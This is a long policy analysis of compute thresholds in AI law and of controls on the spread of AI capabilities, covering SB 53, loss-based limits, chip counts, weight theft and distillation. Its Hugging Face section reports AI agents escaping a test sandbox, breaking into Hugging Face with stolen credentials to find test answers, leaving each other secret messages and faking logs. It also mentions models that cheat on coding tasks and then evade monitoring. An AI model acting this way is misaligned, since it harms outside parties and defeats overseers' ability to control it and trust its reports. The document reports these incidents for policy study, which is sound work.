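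The statement covers only models that Anthropic released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that Kaplan's charts end with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model. Large developers in California must assess the risks of using their frontier models internally, but only for models above the line. Anthropic did not say how much compute it used to train the three internal models.

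Training runs below the American threshold may soon be able to match the strongest models of mid-2026 too. Vladimir_Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 x 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then make each operation about three times as effective. On those assumptions, a developer could match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP, exactly the American threshold, only months after its release.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

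In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models took an internal hacking test with their safety filters switched off. They found a previously unknown flaw in a service connected to their isolated test environment and used it to reach the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they expected to find the test answers.

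OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. He was referring to the kinds of incident SB 53 covers, which are not defined by compute. KQED reports that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that SB 53 excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

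The exclusion may be narrower than that. Under the statute, a model's deception of its developer is a reportable incident if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, but according to Mission Local, the evaluation group METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. A stricter regulator might have asked whether the exclusion applied.

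According to IT之家, McCandlish gave a different reason for the gap, saying that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That could also be true, because SB 53's incident rules apply only to frontier models. If GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model involved were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, nothing they did was reportable in California. OpenAI rarely discloses training compute, so outsiders can't check.

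Either way, a lower threshold alone would not have made OpenAI report, because the incident would still have failed the injury test. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, believes that the one Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered the incident. That bill also had a 10^26 threshold, so Wiener evidently thinks the problem lies in the incident rules. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

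Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws in September 2026. The Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, and the state published it on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
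- Developers should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified procedures for shutting down their models, which the state could order in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

This summary recommends no change to the 10^26 threshold and does not attribute the Hugging Face gap to it. It cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms as a reason for more oversight in general. The governor's own account of the review therefore does not support McCandlish's explanation.

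The first recommendation could still do more about efficient models than a lower threshold would. If it covers "all AI companies" literally, as it appears to, the baseline duties would apply to a company however little compute it used. That would answer an objection Newsom raised in 2024, when he vetoed the earlier bill partly because it covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models" and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. Standards for every AI company would also apply to thousands of firms whose products pose no catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to decide how light the lowest tier of duties should be.

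*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats which companies to cover as one of the first choices California has to make in carrying out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. By that standard, missing an efficient model below the law's threshold is a loss even if the model never harms anyone, because the state learns nothing from it about what such models can do.

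The review has no legal force until the legislature acts on it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the one with the 10^26 figure. The first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027.

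## Proposed replacements for a single compute line

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year. The department must consider that developers should be able to tell before training a model whether the law will apply to them, that this decision should be as simple as possible, and that people other than the developer should be able to verify it. The department must also hear from outside groups, and it accepted comments until June 2026.

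The 10^26 threshold does well on advance notice and simplicity because developers estimate their compute anyway to reserve chips and only have to compare that total with one number. It does worse on verification. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude models until Anthropic corrected them in December 2026.

The statute omits a fourth test, whether a trigger still works once developers can reach the same capability with smaller training runs. The department must instead keep the term "frontier model" attached to models at the frontier, and a definition that fully met this stated aim would exclude a cheap model that matches last year's leader.

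### A lower line for large developers

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed a lower threshold. It would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending alternative would cover a rich laboratory that sells very little, which SB 53's $500 million revenue test does not cover. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

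The lower threshold mainly delays the problem, by roughly one to two years if efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year. Anthropic expects the threshold to become less effective over time and suggests that lawmakers may later need one based on capabilities. Its framework also reduces the problem inside large companies, because covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models they serve to customers, including those below 10^25 FLOP.

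OpenAI had published its own proposals eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the proposals go into far more detail on overriding state laws than on defining thresholds.

A draft bill written by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, and David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked its 10^25 compute line. He wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", although some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Safety advocates had the opposite complaint, that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

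Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, if it stood alone, would come to cover many start-ups. Heim and Koessler put the cost of such a run at about $7 million in 2024. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the same run costs about $3.6 million in 2026 and $1.8 million in 2028, which many start-ups can afford. But the June framework also has a size test, so a start-up with $20 million in revenue that trained a model with 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP would have no obligations under it. This answers Sacks only if the bill keeps the same test.

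Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, arguing that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which reports the argument, puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the threshold. The argument about compliance costs applies to any rule with fixed costs, and it supports a test of company size more than a higher compute threshold.

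### Company size and spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A company knows its own size long before it starts a training run, and outsiders can check much of it in audited accounts. A law that counts total revenue is simpler to apply than one that counts only AI revenue, because it is hard to say how much of Google's advertising revenue, for example, comes from AI.

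A company-based trigger would fix one gap in SB 53. Anthropic is a frontier developer under that law, but it does not have to report an incident involving an Opus model trained below 10^26 FLOP. If duties applied to the company and covered all its models, the size of each training run would no longer matter. The trigger would still miss a small company that matched the leaders with little compute, which DeepSeek-V3 showed is possible.

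Legislators can also measure size by what a company spends on training. Michigan's House Bill 4668, introduced in 2025, would cover developers that spent at least $100 million over 12 months on computing to train foundation models, including at least $5 million on a single model. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 x 10^26 FLOP. Two years later it buys about twice that, and better algorithms get more capability from each operation. A fixed dollar line therefore exempts stronger models every year and loosens faster than a fixed FLOP line.

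This matters more for followers than for the leaders. Followers could spend $90 million a year on training and not be covered by the law while their models improved, whereas Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in a single quarter of 2026.

Spending totals also depend on what companies have to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could game a rule that counts only the final training run or leaves out abandoned versions of a model. The difference can be large. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, about six times the roughly $700 million that ten runs of 10^26 FLOP would cost at Heim and Koessler's price.

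The paper proposes counting the compute used by teacher models in distillation, which SB 53 doesn't mention, and excluding openly available resources. If those resources include downloadable weights, a company that fine-tuned a powerful open model would count only the compute it added.

### Testing capability directly

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. A version of this idea is already in the EU's AI Act, which defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

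A capability trigger would apply however little compute a developer used to train the model. A trigger set at the top Epoch Capabilities Index score of February 2026 would have covered OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, which reached that score five months later.

The same trigger gives developers little advance notice because they can't test a model before it exists. They can forecast its score from earlier models, but a small error could put the model on the wrong side of the line, and index scores have a margin of error of several points.

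Test results also depend on how the tester runs the model. The AI Security Institute found that agents complete much longer cybersecurity tasks when allowed more tokens. A legal definition would have to set a token limit, and any limit would become too low as tokens got cheaper.

Regulators would also have to decide which models to test. If they choose by training compute, they will miss the efficient models that capability testing is meant to find. If they test every model, they will test thousands of harmless ones. A short automated test for any model above a low compute floor, followed by full testing for those that score well, would reduce both problems. It would still depend on small developers running the short test honestly, even though a low score would spare them further duties.

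### A line that updates itself

Legislators who keep a compute threshold could specify in advance how it will change. If a threshold of 10^26 FLOP rose fourfold each year to track the largest training runs, it would reach 6.4 x 10^27 after three years. If it instead fell fourfold each year to track the compute needed for a fixed capability, it would reach about 1.6 x 10^24, roughly four thousand times lower than under the first schedule.

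A threshold that rises with the largest training run keeps the regulator's work manageable, as Kumar and Manning found for a line set at a tenth of that run. But it would miss every cheaper model that reproduces an older capability. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which companies rarely disclose, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and publish a new threshold each year.

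A threshold that falls on a published schedule keeps covering models of the same capability, and developers could plan for it. After three years, however, a training run at the threshold would cost about $200,000, allowing for cheaper chips, so the law would apply to universities and small start-ups. Exempting developers by size would let small ones train the same models without reporting them, which the falling threshold was meant to prevent.

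A regulator can avoid committing to either schedule by revising the threshold as evidence comes in. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend its thresholds by delegated act, without a new law, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The California legislature would still have to pass any change.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text. He measures this with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

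Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first uses them, and to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. An example milestone would be a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

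This is a voluntary promise to pause at a certain point, whereas a compute threshold triggers legal duties. A legislature could still use loss as a trigger. Its clear advantage over FLOP is that better pretraining methods wouldn't let a model avoid the limit. If the limit were a loss of 0.70, it would apply to a developer that reached that loss with 10^25 FLOP as well as to one that needed 10^26. A METR employee, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

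Developers can also roughly predict the loss of a large run beforehand by extrapolating from small runs, and they can monitor the loss during training and stop the run.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit, first because loss does not capture reinforcement learning. In Lorica's comparison, for example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but very different capability scores. In Anthropic figures cited in a Sina Finance column, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876, compared with about 0.90) but also a lower score (137, compared with 149). A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

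Ivanov estimated how much progress would get past such a limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He fitted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of the underlying pretrained model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points at the open-weight frontier.

If closed models behave the same way, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. But open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of their gains at a fixed loss may not be available to the leading developers.

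Kaplan's second objection is that developers can manipulate the measure. If a model gives zero probability to any token that appears in the test, its loss is infinite. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still comply with any limit.

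An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from ordinary engineering. For example, a company might train for a different objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, or change how it splits text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and retrain models briefly to bring out abilities that a developer has hidden.

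Even honest measurements of loss per token need adjusting before they can be compared. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1.04 per word. If one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other 1.6, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65, and only the second is low enough to cross a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind for his 19 models, but outsiders can't do the same for closed models without the companies' help.

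Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The Sina Finance column cites an Anthropic study from November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and evade monitoring. A limit meant to give safety researchers more time could therefore steer companies towards the kind of training those researchers understand least.

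Developers could also keep improving their pretraining methods while the limit was in force, then use all the improvements at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues call these unused methods an "overhang" and warn that leaks or theft could pass them to others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing the research itself. Companies would log how they use their chips, publish the share going to each purpose every two weeks, and have an auditor check the figures. In one example, the share used for improving capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. The plan limits companies already under supervision and would not help a regulator find new ones.

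Larsen and colleagues still favour adopting a loss limit, with a third party to judge compliance, because they think that any slowdown is worth having and that companies could improve the standard later.

Loss is better supported as an early warning than as a limit. Developers know a model's loss when pretraining ends, before they finish post-training and safety tests. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast a model's strength. Mowshowitz argues that loss figures from different companies need not be comparable at first, because each company's own trend is already informative.

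OpenAI's trend shows what a warning might look like. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured before the trend broke in early 2026, OpenAI would have taken almost three years to go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70. At the rate since then, it would take about five months. A regulator that saw the change could start preparing tests without having to decide what score should make training illegal. The warning would cover new capabilities at the frontier, but not a small model that learned them from a stronger one, since distillation can add ability without much improvement in the underlying pretrained model.

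### Whether to keep a compute line at all

Defenders of compute thresholds say they protect small developers. A university that trains a model with 10^23 FLOP can ignore the law without hiring a lawyer or running a safety test. If legislators replaced the threshold with capability tests alone, the university would have to show that its model was weak enough to be exempt.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues for dropping compute thresholds. A threshold gives large companies a reason to use less compute. Start-ups, academics and Chinese companies short of chips already have that reason, and anyone can freely copy many of the methods they find. Heim and Koessler answered the point about large companies by noting that a company that cuts its compute gets a weaker model. That is true at any given moment, but less reassuring when better methods make up the loss within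 months.

A compute threshold also protects fewer companies each year, because falling chip prices bring more of them over it. A test of company size now protects them better. Alongside a size test, a compute threshold would serve only to exempt large companies that train only small models, such as a bank with a fraud detector, and a low threshold is enough for that.

Such a combination is also easier to pass into law than compulsory testing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding American bills made little progress, while more modest ones that follow industry practice became law. The combination does not cover small developers with strong models. Among these proposals, only capability tests and a falling compute threshold would cover them.

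| Trigger | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders verify it? | Works when capability moves to smaller runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Mostly | Only with company or cloud records | No |
| 10^25 FLOP plus a size test | Yes | Fairly | Partly, from accounts | For one to two years longer, at large companies |
| Company size alone | Yes | Yes, if it uses total revenue | Mostly, from accounts | At large companies only |
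| Annual training spending | Usually | Depends on accounting rules | Partly, from cloud bills | Only while the company keeps spending |
| Capability tests | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, if someone tests the model |
| FLOP line that rises with the largest run | If a regulator publishes it | Yes | Only with company or cloud records | No |
| FLOP line that falls with efficiency | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Yes | Only with company or cloud records | Yes, but it soon covers very cheap runs |
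| Pretraining loss | Roughly | No | Only with auditors and a shared text | For better pretraining only |

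## What the migration of capability does to proliferation control

Governments want to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from hostile states and criminals, regardless of which developers a compute threshold covers. They rely on chip export limits, checks on cloud customers, security around model weights, limits on who may use a model, and developers' decisions about what to publish. A capability can reach a new owner by four routes, and each of these controls acts on only some of them.

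| Route | Controls that act on it | What weakens them as costs fall |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Chip export limits, cloud customer checks | The run needs fewer chips and less money, so it looks like ordinary business |
| Downloading open weights | The developer's release decision | More developers can build models worth releasing, and the models run on common hardware |
| Stealing weights | Weight security | Strong models fit in smaller files, which are quicker to copy |
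| Distilling from a model on sale | Access limits, detection of suspicious accounts | Tokens get cheaper, and open models can serve as teachers |

### Chips needed for a new training run

With the same round numbers as for DeepSeek-V3 (10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation), one Nvidia H100 running for ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, contributes

10^15 x 0.4 x 7.8 x 10^6 = about 3.1 x 10^21 FLOP.

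Dividing the size of a run by that number gives how many chips the run needs. The table also uses an assumed power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling, and the rental price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024.

| Training run | H100s for 90 days | Eight-chip servers | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 4,000 | 45 megawatts | $70 million |
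| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 400 | 4.5 megawatts | $7 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 40 | 0.45 megawatts | $700,000 |

An inspector could plausibly find a 45-megawatt site without the owner's help. It uses as much electricity as about 35,000 American homes, and its large grid connection and cooling equipment show up in utility records and satellite photographs. A 4.5-megawatt site looks like any other mid-sized data centre, and an inspector couldn't tell from outside whether it trains models or hosts websites. Forty servers take up about ten racks, which fit in one room of an office or university.

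Cloud companies can see more because they know who rents what. They could reasonably review by hand any customer who wants 3,200 linked chips for three months. Orders for 320 chips are much less unusual, and flagging them all would mostly catch harmless start-ups. Pilz and colleagues recommended that large cloud providers check their customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and prepare to shut down models that are causing harm. They based this on the assumption that the worst risks come from the models with the largest compute budgets. If a capability moves to smaller runs, providers have to check many more customers to find the same danger.

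A developer willing to train for longer needs fewer chips. Over a year, 7,900 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and 790 could complete one of 10^25. Pretraining needs closely linked chips, but generating a model's practice attempts for reinforcement learning does not, so a developer could also rent chips for that stage from several providers.

The falling compute requirement makes all of this easier. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, matching it two years from now would take about 3,600 H100s for 90 days if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about 900 if it falls sixfold. Runs of this size can produce strong models. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used the equivalent of about 1,300 chips for 90 days.

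The same change weakens chip export limits. A smuggler supplying a 10^26 run has to move thousands of servers, while one supplying a 10^24 run has to move 40. But export limits still restrict the chips that a country's AI companies need for experiments and for serving customers. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, told a meeting in Beijing that the performance gap with American models "may be widening." Egypt Independent, which reported the remark, cites experts who blame limited access to advanced chips and capital. Export limits can therefore slow a national industry, but they cannot stop one determined group from completing one run. The United States announced further limits on chip sales to China on 16 November 2026.

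### Open and stolen weights

Developers can limit a model's spread by withholding its weights, and this control is strong until they publish them, after which it has no effect. Pilz and colleagues would prefer that developers give vetted researchers controlled access instead. The control also weakens as training gets cheaper, because more developers can then build models worth releasing, and any one of them can make the capability available to everyone.

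Many of those developers are outside the reach of American law. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy built on open models and rapid adoption. The commission leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because of the chip limits. Prominent American developers now build products on top of Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026). A ban on releasing American weights would leave those models available.

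Users of published weights still need chips, but strong models now run on a single gaming card. In 1995, computer makers told the Stanford export study that they could perhaps track a few thousand machines, but gaming cards sell in the millions. Chip limits still have some value because they restrict scale. Someone with one card can run one copy of a model, so an attack that needs ten thousand copies at once still requires a data centre.

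Theft matters most for models that are not for sale. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, governments and possibly major terrorist groups to attempt it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and a thief could close it without doing any training. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on weight security and alignment.

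Efficiency gains make stealing model weights easier but less rewarding. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each fills two terabytes, which takes over four hours to send through a one-gigabit connection. A 32-billion-parameter model compressed to about four bits fills 17 gigabytes and takes just over two minutes. Security staff who watch for large outgoing transfers have a much better chance of stopping the larger one. Stolen weights save the thief only the time it would take to train an equivalent model, and that time shrinks as the compute requirement falls. Laws that require developers to protect their weights usually apply only above a compute threshold, so the owner of a strong model trained with less compute decides how much to protect it.

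### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

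According to the advisory, the companies got around the American developers' access limits by using resellers that hide users' details and grey-market proxies, known as "transfer stations", that defeat regional bans. Teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switched to another path when a developer blocked one. The agencies advise American companies to look for unusual accounts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers would spoil the training data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it.

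Distillation is difficult to detect because it needs so little data. Ten billion tokens are enough for a million long reasoning traces, and a company that spreads them over 1,000 accounts uses only ten million per account. AI agents sometimes use five times that on a single cybersecurity task. Distillers do want an unusually high share of output tokens, which sellers can look for. Price is hardly an obstacle. Ten billion output tokens cost $500,000 from Fable 5 at its June 2026 list price, and $400,000 from Fable 5.2 by December.

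Some useful distillation is far too small to notice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse a single expensive query many times. According to MyJoyOnline, Reuters also found that researchers linked to the Chinese military use distillation widely.

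Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. China's embassy had earlier dismissed a White House memo making similar accusations as "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*). Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing ones.

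The two sides disagree most about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The advisory is weaker evidence for Washington's view than it looks, because its list of copied models contradicts its dates for DeepSeek's campaign. It says the campaign took place between late 2024 and mid-2025 and that the data helped train V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both came out in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the campaign dates would still be wrong.

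The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, CSET's translation of a Chinese government statement. DW reported that K3 rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks. When K3 came out, Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than seven weeks, which was long enough to collect its answers and use them in post-training but too short to pretrain a large model on them. Moonshot must already have had a strong base model, which required chips and good engineering.

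The amounts of data support the same conclusion. Ten billion tokens is less than 1% of the text that DeepMind used to pretrain Chinchilla in 2022, so distilled answers cannot replace pretraining. They can still account for a large part of the final benchmark score, since training on even a small number of reasoning traces raises scores so much. Both claims could therefore be true, because one is about what produced the model and the other is about what closed the last few points of the gap.

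Unreleased models would provide a better test of whether distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up, because outsiders cannot buy answers from the internal models that Anthropic and OpenAI now hold. If Chinese companies match those models as quickly as they matched earlier ones on public sale, distillation cannot be the main reason. Tighter access limits would widen the gap only if Washington is right about distillation. If the developers are right, chip limits are the more useful control, though better algorithms weaken them every year.

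Neither control helps much once a strong open-weight model exists, because its owner cannot limit access. Anyone can use it as a teacher and generate as many answers as their chips allow.

### International agreements that verify compute

Several proposals for an international agreement to slow or pause AI development would verify compliance by monitoring large groups of chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check software. One of them, Plan A, would make advances in training algorithms public. According to backslashN, the rationale is that publication is safe as long as inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use the methods.

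Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP casts doubt on that reasoning. backslashN suggests that unmonitored chips could become dangerous soon, or may already be. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed and that a pause therefore cannot last as long, because frontier models need less compute than people thought and algorithmic progress comes more easily. Under Plan A, a secret project would get that progress without having to produce it.

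Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. By the estimate described earlier, matching Fable 5 still takes about 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 takes more. A secret project to match Fable 5 would need 32,000 H100s for 90 days or 7,900 for a year. A government might hide the smaller cluster, which would draw about 11 megawatts, but a criminal group would struggle to. Vladimir_Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's postponed model would take about 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP, or 480,000 H100s for 90 days, which nobody could hide.

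The reply is convincing about the present, although its figures are guesses. How long the reply stays true depends on how fast the compute requirement falls. Suppose a secret project has 1,000 H100s, which can perform 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP in a year. The table shows how long the project would have to wait before starting a year-long run that matched a given model.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Model that takes 10^26 FLOP today | Model that takes 10^27 FLOP today |
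|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.1 years | 10.8 years |
| 3x | 1.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 6x | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

The first row represents an agreement that also slows algorithmic research. Slowing research would extend a pause far more than enabling inspectors to detect clusters one-tenth the size. Plan A's policy of publishing every advance works against that slowdown, and this drawback grows with the length of the pause. Keeping methods secret would slow a covert project but would make it harder for the parties to check one another.

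Algorithms that give larger gains at larger scales help the inspectors a little, because a secret project limited to small runs would get less from published methods than the table assumes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses an invented example in which a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. But a project with 1,000 chips would work at about 10^25 FLOP and get most of the benefit.

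The calculation also leaves out the possibility of building on existing models. A secret project could start from downloaded weights or train on answers bought from a commercial model, and so need much less compute than one starting from scratch. An agreement that limited only large training runs would not restrict either method.

A limit on each run would still let declared companies do any number of smaller runs. Some recent proposals would instead limit the total compute a company spends on improving its models. Dean and Larsen concede that simple logging of chip use would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they estimate that stricter audits could still hold the error to about 6%. If that error is a share of the company's total compute, a company with half a million H100s could hide 30,000, nearly enough for a run of 10^26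 FLOP every 90 days.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, discuss which work a limit on the pace of AI development should cover. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for pacing the frontier, but a proliferation control with the same exemption would miss distillation into small models, which can add a great deal of capability with about 10^21 FLOP.

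An agreement based on monitoring chips is most useful for capabilities that only the largest runs can produce. To stop others from reproducing those capabilities a few years later, inspectors would have to track ever smaller clusters, or the parties would also have to restrict algorithmic research, published weights and access to models. Pilz and colleagues thought a coordinated pause would work only while few developers had the capability, and that even strict worldwide oversight of compute might not fully control the capability's spread.

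### Using the lag to prepare defences

If capabilities will spread anyway, governments can use the time before they do. Pilz and colleagues recommend using this critical period in several ways:

- Governments should require leading developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and share the results early.
- They should pay developers to build defences with their strongest models, for instance tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.
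- They should control the physical things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.
- They should prepare ways to restrict capabilities against which no defence works.

Heim and Pilz add that governments may sometimes need to buy time by limiting irresponsible groups' access to compute.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing came close to following the second recommendation. Its members had exclusive access to Mythos Preview for about two months before the company began selling a model of the same class to the public. About a month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled that class on key benchmarks. Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than benchmark scores, since open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tests.

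Only some defences can be put in place within a lag of that length. A software company can search its own code with a strong model and publish fixes within weeks. Hospitals, factories and water utilities may take much longer to install them, and some old equipment never gets them. Legislation is slower still. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later, longer than any of the measured lags. Defences that need a new law therefore have to be in place before the capability appears, so officials have to act on forecasts and early warnings from the developers.

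The defenders' advantage also depends on the strength of the attacker. Defenders start with a large advantage over a criminal group with a few chips, because leading developers can run more copies of better models. Pilz and colleagues expect a much smaller advantage over a hostile state, which can train models closer to the frontier. Some defences also create risks. An automatic system that protects a sensitive network may need permission to act without human approval, and one that detects manipulation may have to read private messages.

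Biology is the hardest case. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model, so a lead in capability might not help the defender. Biological capability also doesn't always require a large training run. Pilz and colleagues single out AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor, because similar design tools could one day help someone develop a biological weapon. They put its training compute at 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could now perform in about three days. No compute threshold, cloud check or inspection of large clusters could detect a run of that size.

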